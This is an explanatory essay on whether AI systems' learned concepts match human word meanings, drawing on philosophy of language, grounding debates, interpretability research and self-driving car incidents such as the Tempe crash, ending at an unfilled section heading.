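# Communicating with AI systems whose concepts may differ from human concepts

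## Concepts, representations and the three questions

People direct AI systems with ordinary words. A programmer asks a chatbot for "readable" code, and a bank tells its customer-service model to be "honest". They assume that the system will apply these words to roughly the same things as a person would. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers adjusted during training rather than from hand-written rules. A network may have learned to group things differently from the people who talk to it. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that this problem comes before the better-known one of giving AI systems human values, because people state their values in words. Philosophers of language and cognitive scientists study parts of the problem, as do researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens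 inside trained networks.

Self-driving cars are a convenient example because their mistakes are physical and public bodies investigate them. Some of these cars already exchange messages with people. According to preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The word "pedestrian" is plainer than "active signals" and is enough to set out the basic terms.

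### What a network has in place of a definition

A concept is a way of sorting cases, including ones nobody has met yet, into those that fall under it and those that do not. The human concept of a pedestrian includes a jogger, a child stepping off a kerb and a man walking his bicycle, but not a cyclist or a shop mannequin. The set of all cases that fall under a concept is its extension. No one can list the whole extension of "pedestrian", because it includes people not yet born.

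Definitions of "concept" vary between authors. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, call a concept a "unit of knowledge", meaning something useful for a task with the irrelevant parts removed. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, speak of "equivalence classes, evaluations, skills". An equivalence class is a group of things that count as the same for some purpose, which is close to defining a concept as a way of sorting things. The sorting definition is practical because we can test whether a person and a machine mean different things by looking for a case that the person includes and the machine leaves out.

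A driving network contains weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine what it computes, but no dictionary entry for "pedestrian". A camera frame enters the network as a grid of numbers. The first layer combines these numbers according to its weights and passes the result to the next layer. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is called an activation. Activations change with every frame, while the weights stay the same once training ends.

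A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that the network uses. Suppose one layer produces a list *a* of 1,000 numbers, and researchers find 1,000 coefficients *v* such that the weighted sum

*v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*₁₀₀₀*a*₁₀₀₀

comes out high when a person on foot is in the frame and low otherwise. The pattern then carries information about pedestrians. But if the researchers could erase it and the later layers still gave the same labels and the same braking, the network would not be using it, and it would not count as a representation. Rane and colleagues make a similar point about comparing the geometry of a network's internal states with human judgements: a good correspondence does not guarantee that the network uses the concept as a person would. Looking for a single weighted sum also presupposes that the network stores the concept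 in this simple form. Schut and colleagues, who rely on the same presupposition in their work on chess, call it a strong one with a surprising amount of empirical support, and they accept that they may miss concepts stored in other ways.

The representation is a pattern in the activations. The network's concept of a pedestrian is how the network would sort every possible frame using that pattern and everything computed from it.

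The network learns this pattern from video frames in which people have marked the pedestrians. Its weights start out as random numbers, so its first guesses are worthless. For each frame, a formula measures how far the guess is from the human label, and an algorithm works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error. It adjusts all the weights accordingly, then repeats the process with more frames. No one ever enters a definition such as "a human being travelling on foot". The network gets a finite number of labels, and any way of sorting that reproduces them gives the same low error. Which one it learns depends on more than the labels. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) lists exposure to stimuli, the training task and the architecture among the factors that affect which representations a system forms, in brains as well as machines. People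 also learn most of their words without definitions, but they have similar bodily, social and linguistic experience behind a word, as Rane and colleagues say of "apple". A driving network has had no such experience.

### Two overlapping circles

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. She presented this picture in an invited talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) summarises the talk. One circle, H, contains what humans have concepts for, and the other, M, contains what machines have concepts for. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains what both have concepts for. H − M contains what only humans have concepts for, and M − H contains what only machines have concepts for.

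Kim's usual example for M − H is a move in the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) said that players can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but still do not know how to generalise it. The move is only suggestive evidence of a machine-only concept, because it is a single act and a concept has to cover many cases. Hewitt and colleagues say only that AlphaGo "may have had" a general pattern behind the move, and Schut and colleagues list sheer computing power as a separate source of superhuman play. In a driving network, a member of M − H might be a texture of laser reflections that certain pedestrians share with certain road signs, which is useful to the network but has no human name. Kim thinks that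 unexpected machine behaviour is likely to come from M − H. This is a reasonable conjecture, since people do not write tests for categories they have never thought of.

To illustrate H − M, she uses the Korean word *jeong*, which names an affection somewhere between liking and love, never romantic, that only grows with time. A foreigner needs to know a good deal of Korean culture to grasp it, and she suggests that some human values are similarly hard for machines to grasp. Another example comes from Tempe, Arizona, where on 18 March 2018 a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB's accident report, the car's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and predicted each object's path partly from the goal it assigned to that class. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away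 from a crosswalk. The car therefore had a category for people on foot but lacked a concept that every human driver has, of a person who is about to cross in the wrong place.

The overlap is less comfortable than it looks. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even for things seemingly in M ∩ H, careful inspection would turn up differences between the human concept and the machine's. On a strict reading this is nearly inevitable: if two concepts are the same only when their extensions are identical, a single disputed frame throws "pedestrian" out of the overlap, and hardly anything stays in. In practice the overlap has to mean concepts that agree closely enough for some purpose, and then it matters where they come apart. (Some researchers expect the circles to merge as models grow, which Hewitt and colleagues dispute.)

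The woman in Tempe was at such an edge. To a person, someone pushing a bicycle is plainly a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the car's log as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | static or along the next lane |
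| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The label "pedestrian" never appears. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions and treated the object as new.

Rane and colleagues cite the crash as a case of an AI system that did not understand the concept of crossing a street without a crosswalk. But in the NTSB's account, the missing goal came from the software's design, and the wrong labels were a separate failure of perception. The software also delayed braking for one second after it registered the emergency, and the human operator was streaming a television show. The log records labels and predicted paths but not activations, so we cannot tell from it whether the car lacked a good representation of people with bicycles or had one that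 the sensor data failed to trigger.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detection models, five of them built specifically for pedestrians, on street images with detailed annotations of body pose. The models did worse on people whose legs were parallel, whose elbows were straight or who stood side-on to the camera, and hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body. People don't consider someone less of a pedestrian because of their pose. One possible explanation is that the networks rely on different evidence than people do. In an article titled *Been Kim*, Kim recalls an older finding from the University of Tübingen that image networks relied more on texture, such as an elephant's skin, than on outline. A person and a network that rely on different evidence can agree on thousands of ordinary cases and still disagree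 when the two kinds of evidence support different answers.

### Three questions

Imagine a car that takes instructions in plain English, and an engineer who types "slow down near pedestrians". Whether the instruction works as she intends depends on three questions:

1. Which representation does the word pick out?
2. Does the learned concept still match the human one in new settings?
3. Can anyone check the match by looking inside the network?

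These are separate questions, and any one of them can have a bad answer while the other two look fine. A single yes-or-no judgment about whether a system understands "pedestrian" therefore can't replace them.

The word in the engineer's instruction may be tied to the wrong pattern in the network. The network may hold several patterns that respond when somebody walks in front of the car, say one for people on foot anywhere and another for people on crosswalks. If nearly everyone in her trials used a crosswalk, she could not tell from the trials which pattern the word had become tied to. If it was the crosswalk pattern, the car will not slow for a man who crosses mid-block, because the instruction never engages the pattern that covers him. This is true even if the pattern for people on foot works in every city and researchers can easily read it off the activations. Rane and colleagues mention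 a real system with a similar fault, an image classifier in which the label "wolf" had become attached to the snow in the background of wolf photographs.

Even if the word picks out the right pattern, and researchers find that pattern and see it respond to every walker in the test footage, the concept can still fail under conditions that the footage left out. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, which drove three 2023 car models with automatic braking at an adult-sized dummy crossing in front of them. With the dummy in black under the brightest street lighting, the Mazda CX-5 shed 84% of its speed on average. With reflective strips on the dummy's limbs and joints, neither the Mazda nor the Honda CR-V slowed at all, at any level of lighting. The third car, a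 Subaru Forester, hit the dummy in only one run of the whole study. Road workers wear such strips because the moving pattern helps human drivers recognise a person quickly, but the strips kept these two cars from braking for the dummy. IIHS does not know why. Its researcher David Kidd suspects that the strips confounded the sensors, in which case the fault may lie in what reached the software rather than in any learned concept, and would need a different repair. Conditions can also be new in a familiar place, as on the Tempe route, which Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

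In the last case, the word picks out the right pattern and the car slows for every pedestrian in every condition anyone tries, but nobody can establish from the network itself that this will continue. One obstacle is that an explanation can look right without depending on what the network has learned. Kim describes a 2018 result about saliency maps, pictures that mark which pixels supposedly mattered to a network's decision. She and her colleagues replaced the weights of a trained image network with random ones, which made its predictions meaningless, but the maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of the trained network. An inspector who saw the outline of a pedestrian light up in such a map would have learned very little about the car's concept of a pedestrian. That result concerns one old family of methods, and later methods read the activations more directly. But even an inspector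 who could follow every weight would need something to compare the network with, such as a mathematical statement of who counts as a pedestrian.

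## Why examples do not settle what a word refers to

An engineer who wants a machine to use "pedestrian" as she does can define the word using other words or show the machine examples. Both methods work well enough between people, but neither settles what the word refers to, for reasons that predate today's neural networks.

### Definitions lead to more words

A definition helps only a reader who already knows some of the words in it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagines someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner can go from entry to entry without finding out what any word means. Harnad says the task is difficult for a person who already speaks another language, since codebreakers manage something similar with the help of a first language and experience of the world. He thinks it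 is impossible for someone with no first language. He argues that purely symbolic programs are in that position, because they manipulate symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes, and any meaning in the output comes from the people reading it. He calls this the symbol grounding problem.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats the dictionary as a graph, a diagram with arrows from each word to the words in its definition. Every word has a definition and the number of words is finite, so anyone who follows the arrows eventually returns to a word she has already passed. She can learn the whole dictionary only if she knows at least one word in every such loop from a source other than the dictionary. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) studies how many words she needs to know this way.

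In a footnote Harnad adds that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more use than the dictionary. Language models learn from roughly this material and now write fluent Chinese. That does not by itself show he was wrong, because his question was where meaning comes from. In another footnote he concedes that builders of AI need not care about this question if symbols alone give them all the performance they want.

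Harnad proposed connecting a few elementary words to the senses. A neural network would receive images of horses, and of things that people might confuse with horses, and adjust its weights until it found features that distinguish them. After learning "stripes" in the same way, the system could use the definition of a zebra as a horse with stripes to recognise a zebra without having received an image of one before. Harnad said that the learned features resolve the confusion only "provisionally", for the sample of alternatives the network has encountered. His remedy avoids defining every word by other words, but it relies on examples, which do not settle what a word refers to.

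### What pointing leaves open

In 1960 the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine described a linguist who visits a people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit", then tries it out on many occasions and notes whether speakers agree. Even if they agree exactly when a rabbit is in view, "gavagai" could still refer to rabbits, to attached parts of rabbits, or to short stages in the lives of rabbits, because all three are always present together. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it.

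The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But first she has to know which local word means "same", and her evidence for that is no better than her evidence for "gavagai". If the expression she takes for "is the same as" really means "belongs to the same animal as", the speakers will answer yes even if "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts. Quine concluded that a linguist can always keep a rival translation consistent with the evidence by changing how she translates other words, and that no further fact makes one translation the correct one. Philosophers still dispute the second claim, but the first alone is a problem for anyone trying to work out a word's reference from examples.

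A driving network might represent whole pedestrians or only their visible parts. Both representations give the same answer about whether there is a pedestrian in the frame. The difference matters when the car has to stay two metres away from a man standing half behind a parked van, because the camera cannot see all of him. An engineer who has only checked whether the network detects pedestrians does not know which representation her word "pedestrian" refers to. Unlike Quine's linguist, she can read the activations, but interpreting each pattern by the frames in which it occurs will not distinguish the two, because both occur in the same frames.

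### Four concepts that fit every label

Quine's rival interpretations of a word agree on every occasion. Ordinary examples have a simpler defect because some kinds of case never come up. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe everything a car encounters, and people have labelled footage of six of the eight possible kinds of case.

| On foot | With a bicycle | On a crosswalk | Example | Human label |
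|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | man walking over a crosswalk | pedestrian |
| yes | no | no | jogger crossing mid-block | pedestrian |
| no | yes | yes | cyclist riding over a crosswalk | not a pedestrian |
| no | yes | no | cyclist riding in the lane | not a pedestrian |
| no | no | yes | car on a crosswalk | not a pedestrian |
| no | no | no | car in the lane | not a pedestrian |
| yes | yes | yes | person pushing a bicycle over a crosswalk | none |
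| yes | yes | no | person pushing a bicycle mid-block | none |

The features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of case. A concept either includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Each label rules out half of those that remain, and after six labels there are 256 / 2⁶ = 4:

- everyone on foot;
- everyone on foot without a bicycle;
- everyone on foot without a bicycle, plus people pushing one on a crosswalk;
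- everyone on foot without a bicycle, plus people pushing one away from a crosswalk.

All four concepts reproduce the labels perfectly, but they disagree about the woman in Tempe, who was pushing a bicycle outside a crosswalk. Two include her and two leave her out, so the labels alone cannot settle whether she belongs. Adding a million more frames of the six familiar kinds would not change this.

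With *n* yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ kinds of case, and labels on *k* of them leave 2 to the power (2ⁿ − *k*) concepts that fit the labels. Ten features describe a street very crudely, but they give 1,024 kinds of case. Labels on 1,000 of these leave 2²⁴ concepts, or nearly 16.8 million.

Filming people pushing bicycles would fill the gap in this table, but in 1955 another American philosopher, Nelson Goodman, described a gap that collecting more examples cannot fill. Given a future date *t*, an object is "grue" if someone observes it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the second implies that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue.

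In the counting example, Goodman's trick amounts to adding a fourth feature, whether the car first encounters the case after *t*. There are now 16 kinds of case. Nobody can label eight of them until *t* arrives, so even complete labels on the other eight leave 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts, as many as there were with three features and no labels. Any other feature that stayed constant across all the examples, such as the country or the make of camera, causes a similar problem, although an engineer who thinks of the camera can at least change it.

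### What a learner finds simple

No child takes "green" to mean grue, because learners have biases that favor some of the concepts that fit their examples over others. Goodman's own answer was that people rightly rely on words with a long record of successful predictions, such as "green", rather than words without one, such as "grue".

Goodman used a partner term, "bleen", to show that whether "green" seems simpler than "grue" depends on which words a person starts with. "Bleen" swaps the two colours in the definition of "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as grue for things first observed before *t* and bleen for everything else. To that person, "green" would be the word with the odd reference to a date.

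The same reversal can happen with the four concepts of a pedestrian. Suppose a learner gives a concept a weight of 1/2 if stating it takes one feature, 1/4 if it takes two and 1/8 if it takes three. Learner A has the three features in the table above. Learner B instead has "walker without a bicycle", "walker with a bicycle" and "on a crosswalk".

| Concept | Features A needs | Weight for A | Features B needs | Weight for B |
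|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on foot | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Only those without a bicycle | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Those without, plus those pushing one on a crosswalk | 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 |
| Those without, plus those pushing one elsewhere | 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 |

Learner A gives 1/2 + 1/8 = 62.5% of the weight to concepts that include a person pushing a bicycle mid-block, while learner B gives those concepts 1/4 + 1/8 = 37.5%. The two learners therefore classify her differently, even though they have seen the same labels and follow the same rule about simplicity.

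A bias towards simple concepts leads people and machines to similar concepts only if they start from similar features. Researchers who expect human and machine concepts to converge have to assume that the starting features are similar, but the older image networks that relied more on texture than on outline are evidence against this assumption.

### Reference from outside the machine

All this assumes that what a word refers to depends on what is inside the learner, which many philosophers deny. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in the community that shared the word could tell them apart.

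Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to language models in a passage that Ostertag (2025) quotes. They write that "the natural histories of words" ground reference, meaning the causal links between a community's use of a word and the thing it names. On this view, a model that lacks beliefs and experiences could still refer to elms. Ostertag points to a difficulty for accounts of this sort, which is that it is unclear what it could mean for an AI tool to engage in a practice.

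In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever discuss an imaginary program called SmartCredit that labels loan applicants "high risk". They look for the label's content in the program's causal history rather than in its inner workings. They also think existing theories of meaning are modelled too closely on humans and would need revision to fit machines.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the opposite view. Almost any expression has several possible interpretations, and the paper argues that only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes select one of them, and that language models have none of the right kind. Mandelkern and Linzen would reject the premise about intentions, so the dispute is about whether an expression's meaning depends on such attitudes, a general question about language that facts about AI systems cannot settle.

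The community view is attractive, but it gives the engineer only a standard of correctness, the usage of the people from whom the system got the word. It doesn't assure her that the system meets that standard. If the view is correct, "pedestrian" in her car's vocabulary refers to pedestrians, and a car that fails to slow for the woman with the bicycle has misapplied the word. If reference depends on inner structure instead, the car's word may mean "person on foot without a bicycle", and the car has applied it correctly, but the woman is in the same danger.

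### The vector grounding problem

A language model handles words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these vectors can be about things outside text, independently of how human readers interpret them. They defend the same view in the final version (2026).

Coelho Mollo and Millière first describe a thought experiment that Bender and Koller devised in 2020 to support the opposite answer. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages by an undersea telegraph. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail at questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often give plausible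 answers to such questions, and they accept that the castaways might never notice the switch. Even so, the octopus has had no contact with coconuts, and its messages seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

Part of the confusion, they think, comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use in five senses:

- *Referential* grounding connects a representation to something in the world, as the word "Paris" and a map of Paris both connect to the city.
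- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as "football" to the feel of kicking.
- *Relational* grounding connects it to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- *Communicative* grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects it to a store of knowledge, such as the medical rules that MYCIN, an early diagnostic program, searched.

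Only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem of symbols being explained only by other symbols. The other four kinds of grounding connect representations to further representations, and what those refer to still has to be explained. This includes sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's own remedy. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the problem by imagining implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do from birth. A network that learned to predict these recordings would link "football" to every sight and sound of the game, but it would have access only to recordings, much as a language model has access only to text.

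On one account, referential grounding has two conditions. First, an internal state must carry information about the thing through a causal chain, which may be long. This is not enough, because smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, and so cannot misrepresent it. Second, evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carried that information. This history of selection gives the state a function, which it can fail to perform. For example, cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges misrepresent the scene when they fire with no edge there, because natural selection kept them for detecting edges. Theories of this type are called teleosemantics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the same account of functions.

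On this view, text meets the causal condition because people who live in the world wrote it. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly. The main argument for the selection condition concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a recent post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that where this training favours accurate answers, success depends on how the world is, so training preserves internal states that carry the relevant information. They claim more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game encoded the position on the board in a way that affected their output.

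On this account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's words to refer to things. A language model that sends commands to a robot gains no new ability to refer merely because the robot moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière do give some weight to newer robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which training shapes perception and action together according to whether the action succeeds.

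Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disputes that language models meet the selection condition. It argues that before fine-tuning, a model's states represent which words tend to occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of the model's answers.

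The objection is strongest when the annotators are wrong. If nearly all of them believe a myth about road safety, training will favour states that help the model repeat it. Those states track what people believe, and there seems to be little reason to describe them as failed attempts to track the facts. The objection is much weaker when a computer program checks the answers, or when a robot either grasps the cup or drops it. One could therefore accept referential grounding for some of a model's words and not for others. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can understand things without states directed at the world, and does not conclude that ungrounded models must be incompetent.

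Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether language models understand anything, so *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. In a comment under the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model then differs from a simple feedback controller, which engineers also tune until it guides behaviour successfully. Perhaps it differs only in degree. That would be a problem for a theory of understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a theory of representation.

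Even if both conditions hold, the engineer faces a more awkward difficulty. Suppose training kept a state because it responded to people on foot. If nobody in the footage was pushing a bicycle, it is just as true that training kept the state because it responded to people on foot without bicycles. The selection history contains the same six kinds of case as the labels, so it does not determine which of the four concepts the state has the function of tracking. Philosophers have long had the same dispute about frogs. A frog catches flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things, and philosophers have never agreed on whether its visual cells represent flies or small, dark, moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept.

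### A model with a perfect record

A chatbot might use "pedestrian" correctly in ten million conversations after learning only from text, like the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. If so, a text-only test cannot distinguish grounding from mastery of language. Harnad proposed a broader test, in which the system has to discriminate, identify and describe the things its words refer to. A chatbot that accepts images can take part of that test, and a good result would be stronger evidence than another ten million conversations. It would still not exclude the rival interpretations Quine described. For example, the chatbot might use "pedestrian" to refer to visible parts of pedestrians, which appear in every picture of a pedestrian. This difference is harmless while the chatbot only talks, but it may cause harm if the chatbot steers a car.

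If a word's reference depends on how a community uses it, the chatbot's record hardly matters. Its word would have referred to pedestrians from the first conversation, even if half its answers had been wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask how the record came about. A chatbot whose training selected internal states for their accuracy would have states about pedestrians, but a giant table of stored replies could produce the same ten million conversations without having any such states.

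Goodman's argument and the counting example apply whichever of these theories is correct. Ten million conversations may contain very few kinds of case. For all other kinds, the record is evidence that the chatbot and its users mean the same thing by a word only if we assume that they find the same concepts simple. We can check that assumption by presenting a case on which the concepts that fit the record give different answers, such as a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

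## How far human and machine concepts differ

Whether the same concepts are simple for people and machines depends partly on what makes them simple. Very different learners, including machines, might arrive at concepts that are simple because of how the world is. But there is no particular reason to expect a network to share concepts that are simple because of human bodies, senses and habits.

### Concepts that the world supplies

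The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls the first possibility the natural abstraction hypothesis. A room holds about 10²⁷ molecules of air, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, summarize almost everything about them that matters to someone outside the room. Wentworth conjectures that most of the world is like this and that many kinds of learner would therefore settle on the same summaries. He also conjectures that ordinary human words mostly name such summaries, which is what an engineer needs to be true when trying to convey a word's meaning to an AI system.

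With David Lorell, Wentworth worked out conditions under which two learners are bound to agree. A latent is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains what people do observe, such as the bias of a bent coin. Call the latent Λ, and call two separate sets of observations *X*₁ and *X*₂. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: for someone who knows Λ, *X*₁ carries no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
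- *Redundancy*: either set of observations is enough by itself to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = *f*(*X*₁) = *g*(*X*₂).

Suppose the coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two batches of 100 flips. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy very nearly holds, because guessing "70%" when a batch contains at least 50 heads, and "30%" otherwise, is wrong less than once in 40,000 batches.

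Suppose a person explains the observations with a natural latent Λ, and a machine explains them with a natural latent Λ′. By redundancy, Λ′ can be computed from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone, with the same result. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so the two computed values are too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ determines Λ′. By the same argument, Λ′ determines Λ, so each latent can be translated into the other. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result survives small errors in both conditions.

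The proof requires the two learners to make the same predictions about the same observations, but a car with a laser scanner and a driver with two eyes do not observe the same things. Both learners must also use natural latents, and many useful concepts may not be natural latents. For example, a turn of the head may be the only sign that somebody is about to step off the kerb, and an observer who missed it could not infer this from the rest of the scene. The proof also does not resolve Quine's problem, because a variable for whole rabbits and a variable for attached rabbit parts carry the same information and so count as translations of each other.

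Chess allows a fairly clean test of whether machine concepts converge with human ones, because a program can learn the game without human help. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. They found that they could predict many human chess concepts accurately from its activations, although its training included no human games and did not reward human-like play. This is good evidence for convergence, but it comes from an unusually favourable case, since the program and human players have the same board and rules and nearly the same goal.

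Even in chess, the agreement may not extend through the whole network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network, with 270 million weights, that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but the deeper layers may still use the human concepts and just store them in a form that is harder to read.

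### Networks compared with one another

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argued that as networks become more capable, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text.

Activations from two networks can't be compared number by number, because they may differ in length and the fifth number in one doesn't correspond to the fifth in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compared neighbours. Given 1,000 captioned photographs, their method finds the ten others closest to each photograph by their activations in the image network. It then finds the ten captions closest to that photograph's caption in the language model, and counts how many of the ten match. The score is the average share of matches, from 0 to 1, and random neighbours would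 score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher against image networks, but the best score was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

Later results are mixed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that learns to translate one text model's vectors into another's without any matched pairs of examples. The similarity between the translated vectors and the true ones was as high as 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. This would hardly be possible if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise some similarity scores. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry, although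 the sets of items that were near neighbours still overlapped significantly across networks.

None of this directly compares a network with a person. The networks learned from photographs people took and sentences people wrote, so they may resemble each other because human choices shaped all their training data. That would still be encouraging for communication, but it would not show that every system that learns about the world must form these concepts.

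### Networks compared with people

Psychologists often use an odd-one-out task to measure how people group things. A volunteer gets three objects, say a duck, a goose and a lorry, and picks the one that belongs least. Over many trios, the choices show which objects the volunteer treats as similar, and a language model can do the same task.

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025) collected 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three objects from language models with and without image input. The 1,854 objects it covered can form more than a billion trios, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices they had. The model described each object with 66 numbers, many of which had a meaning people could recognise, such as whether the object is an animal or food. The resulting representation of the objects was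 similar to the human one but not identical.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025) applied the odd-one-out method to an image network and found that visual properties dominated its choices, while human choices depended more on what the objects are. This fits the older finding about texture and outline. A network may therefore group two photographs for a reason that no human judge would give.

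*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared language models with data from classic psychology experiments in which people sorted about a thousand items into 34 categories and rated how typical each item was of its category. The models recovered the broad categories fairly well but poorly matched people's finer judgements, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

These studies are good evidence that "bird" and "vehicle" mean roughly the same to people and to current models. They are weaker evidence that a particular instruction will work, because a similarity score averages over many easy comparisons. A model could agree with people on 99 of 100 trios and still leave out the woman with the bicycle.

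### Why the gap might widen

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, and they expect the difference to grow. They describe four opposing views and respond to each.

One opposing view is that scale will close the gap between human and machine concepts. Models that could once barely write a paragraph now write poetry and code, so the overlap has grown, and it may keep growing until the two sets of concepts coincide. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap could narrow only while machines were catching up with people. It will widen again, they argue, because systems that surpass people will have knowledge that people lack. They add that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, and that nobody knows how to reason about why.

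The point about meaningless words is strong because it concerns mistakes that persist in very capable models. The argument from superhuman performance is weaker. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division without using any concept that its owner lacks, and a strong system might likewise apply familiar concepts faster or more consistently than people do. How much of a machine's advantage comes from new concepts is an open question in each field.

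Other critics say that existing words are enough, since a long description can replace a missing noun. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this but object to relying on such descriptions. Someone who had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one would communicate badly and could never form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose training new words for machine concepts into the model's vocabulary. If they are right to concede the critics' point, many of the concepts in M − H can be expressed in English, though only at tiresome length.

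The remaining two views come from researchers who want to understand networks in mechanical detail. Some hope for a complete map of a network's parts and their functions. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for large models, and note that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without reaching a meaningful understanding of it. Others want an exact account with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues object that nobody can say how detailed the account should be, since below a network's layers are its individual units, then the code, the silicon and the atoms. An exact account would also help people only to find concepts in a machine, not to convey their own to it.

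Hewitt and colleagues worry that researchers see what they hope to see. In 2017, OpenAI found a single activation in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call it *sentiment*ₘ, as a reminder that it overlaps with the human concept but probably differs from it in systematic ways.

### Contents that no human language expresses

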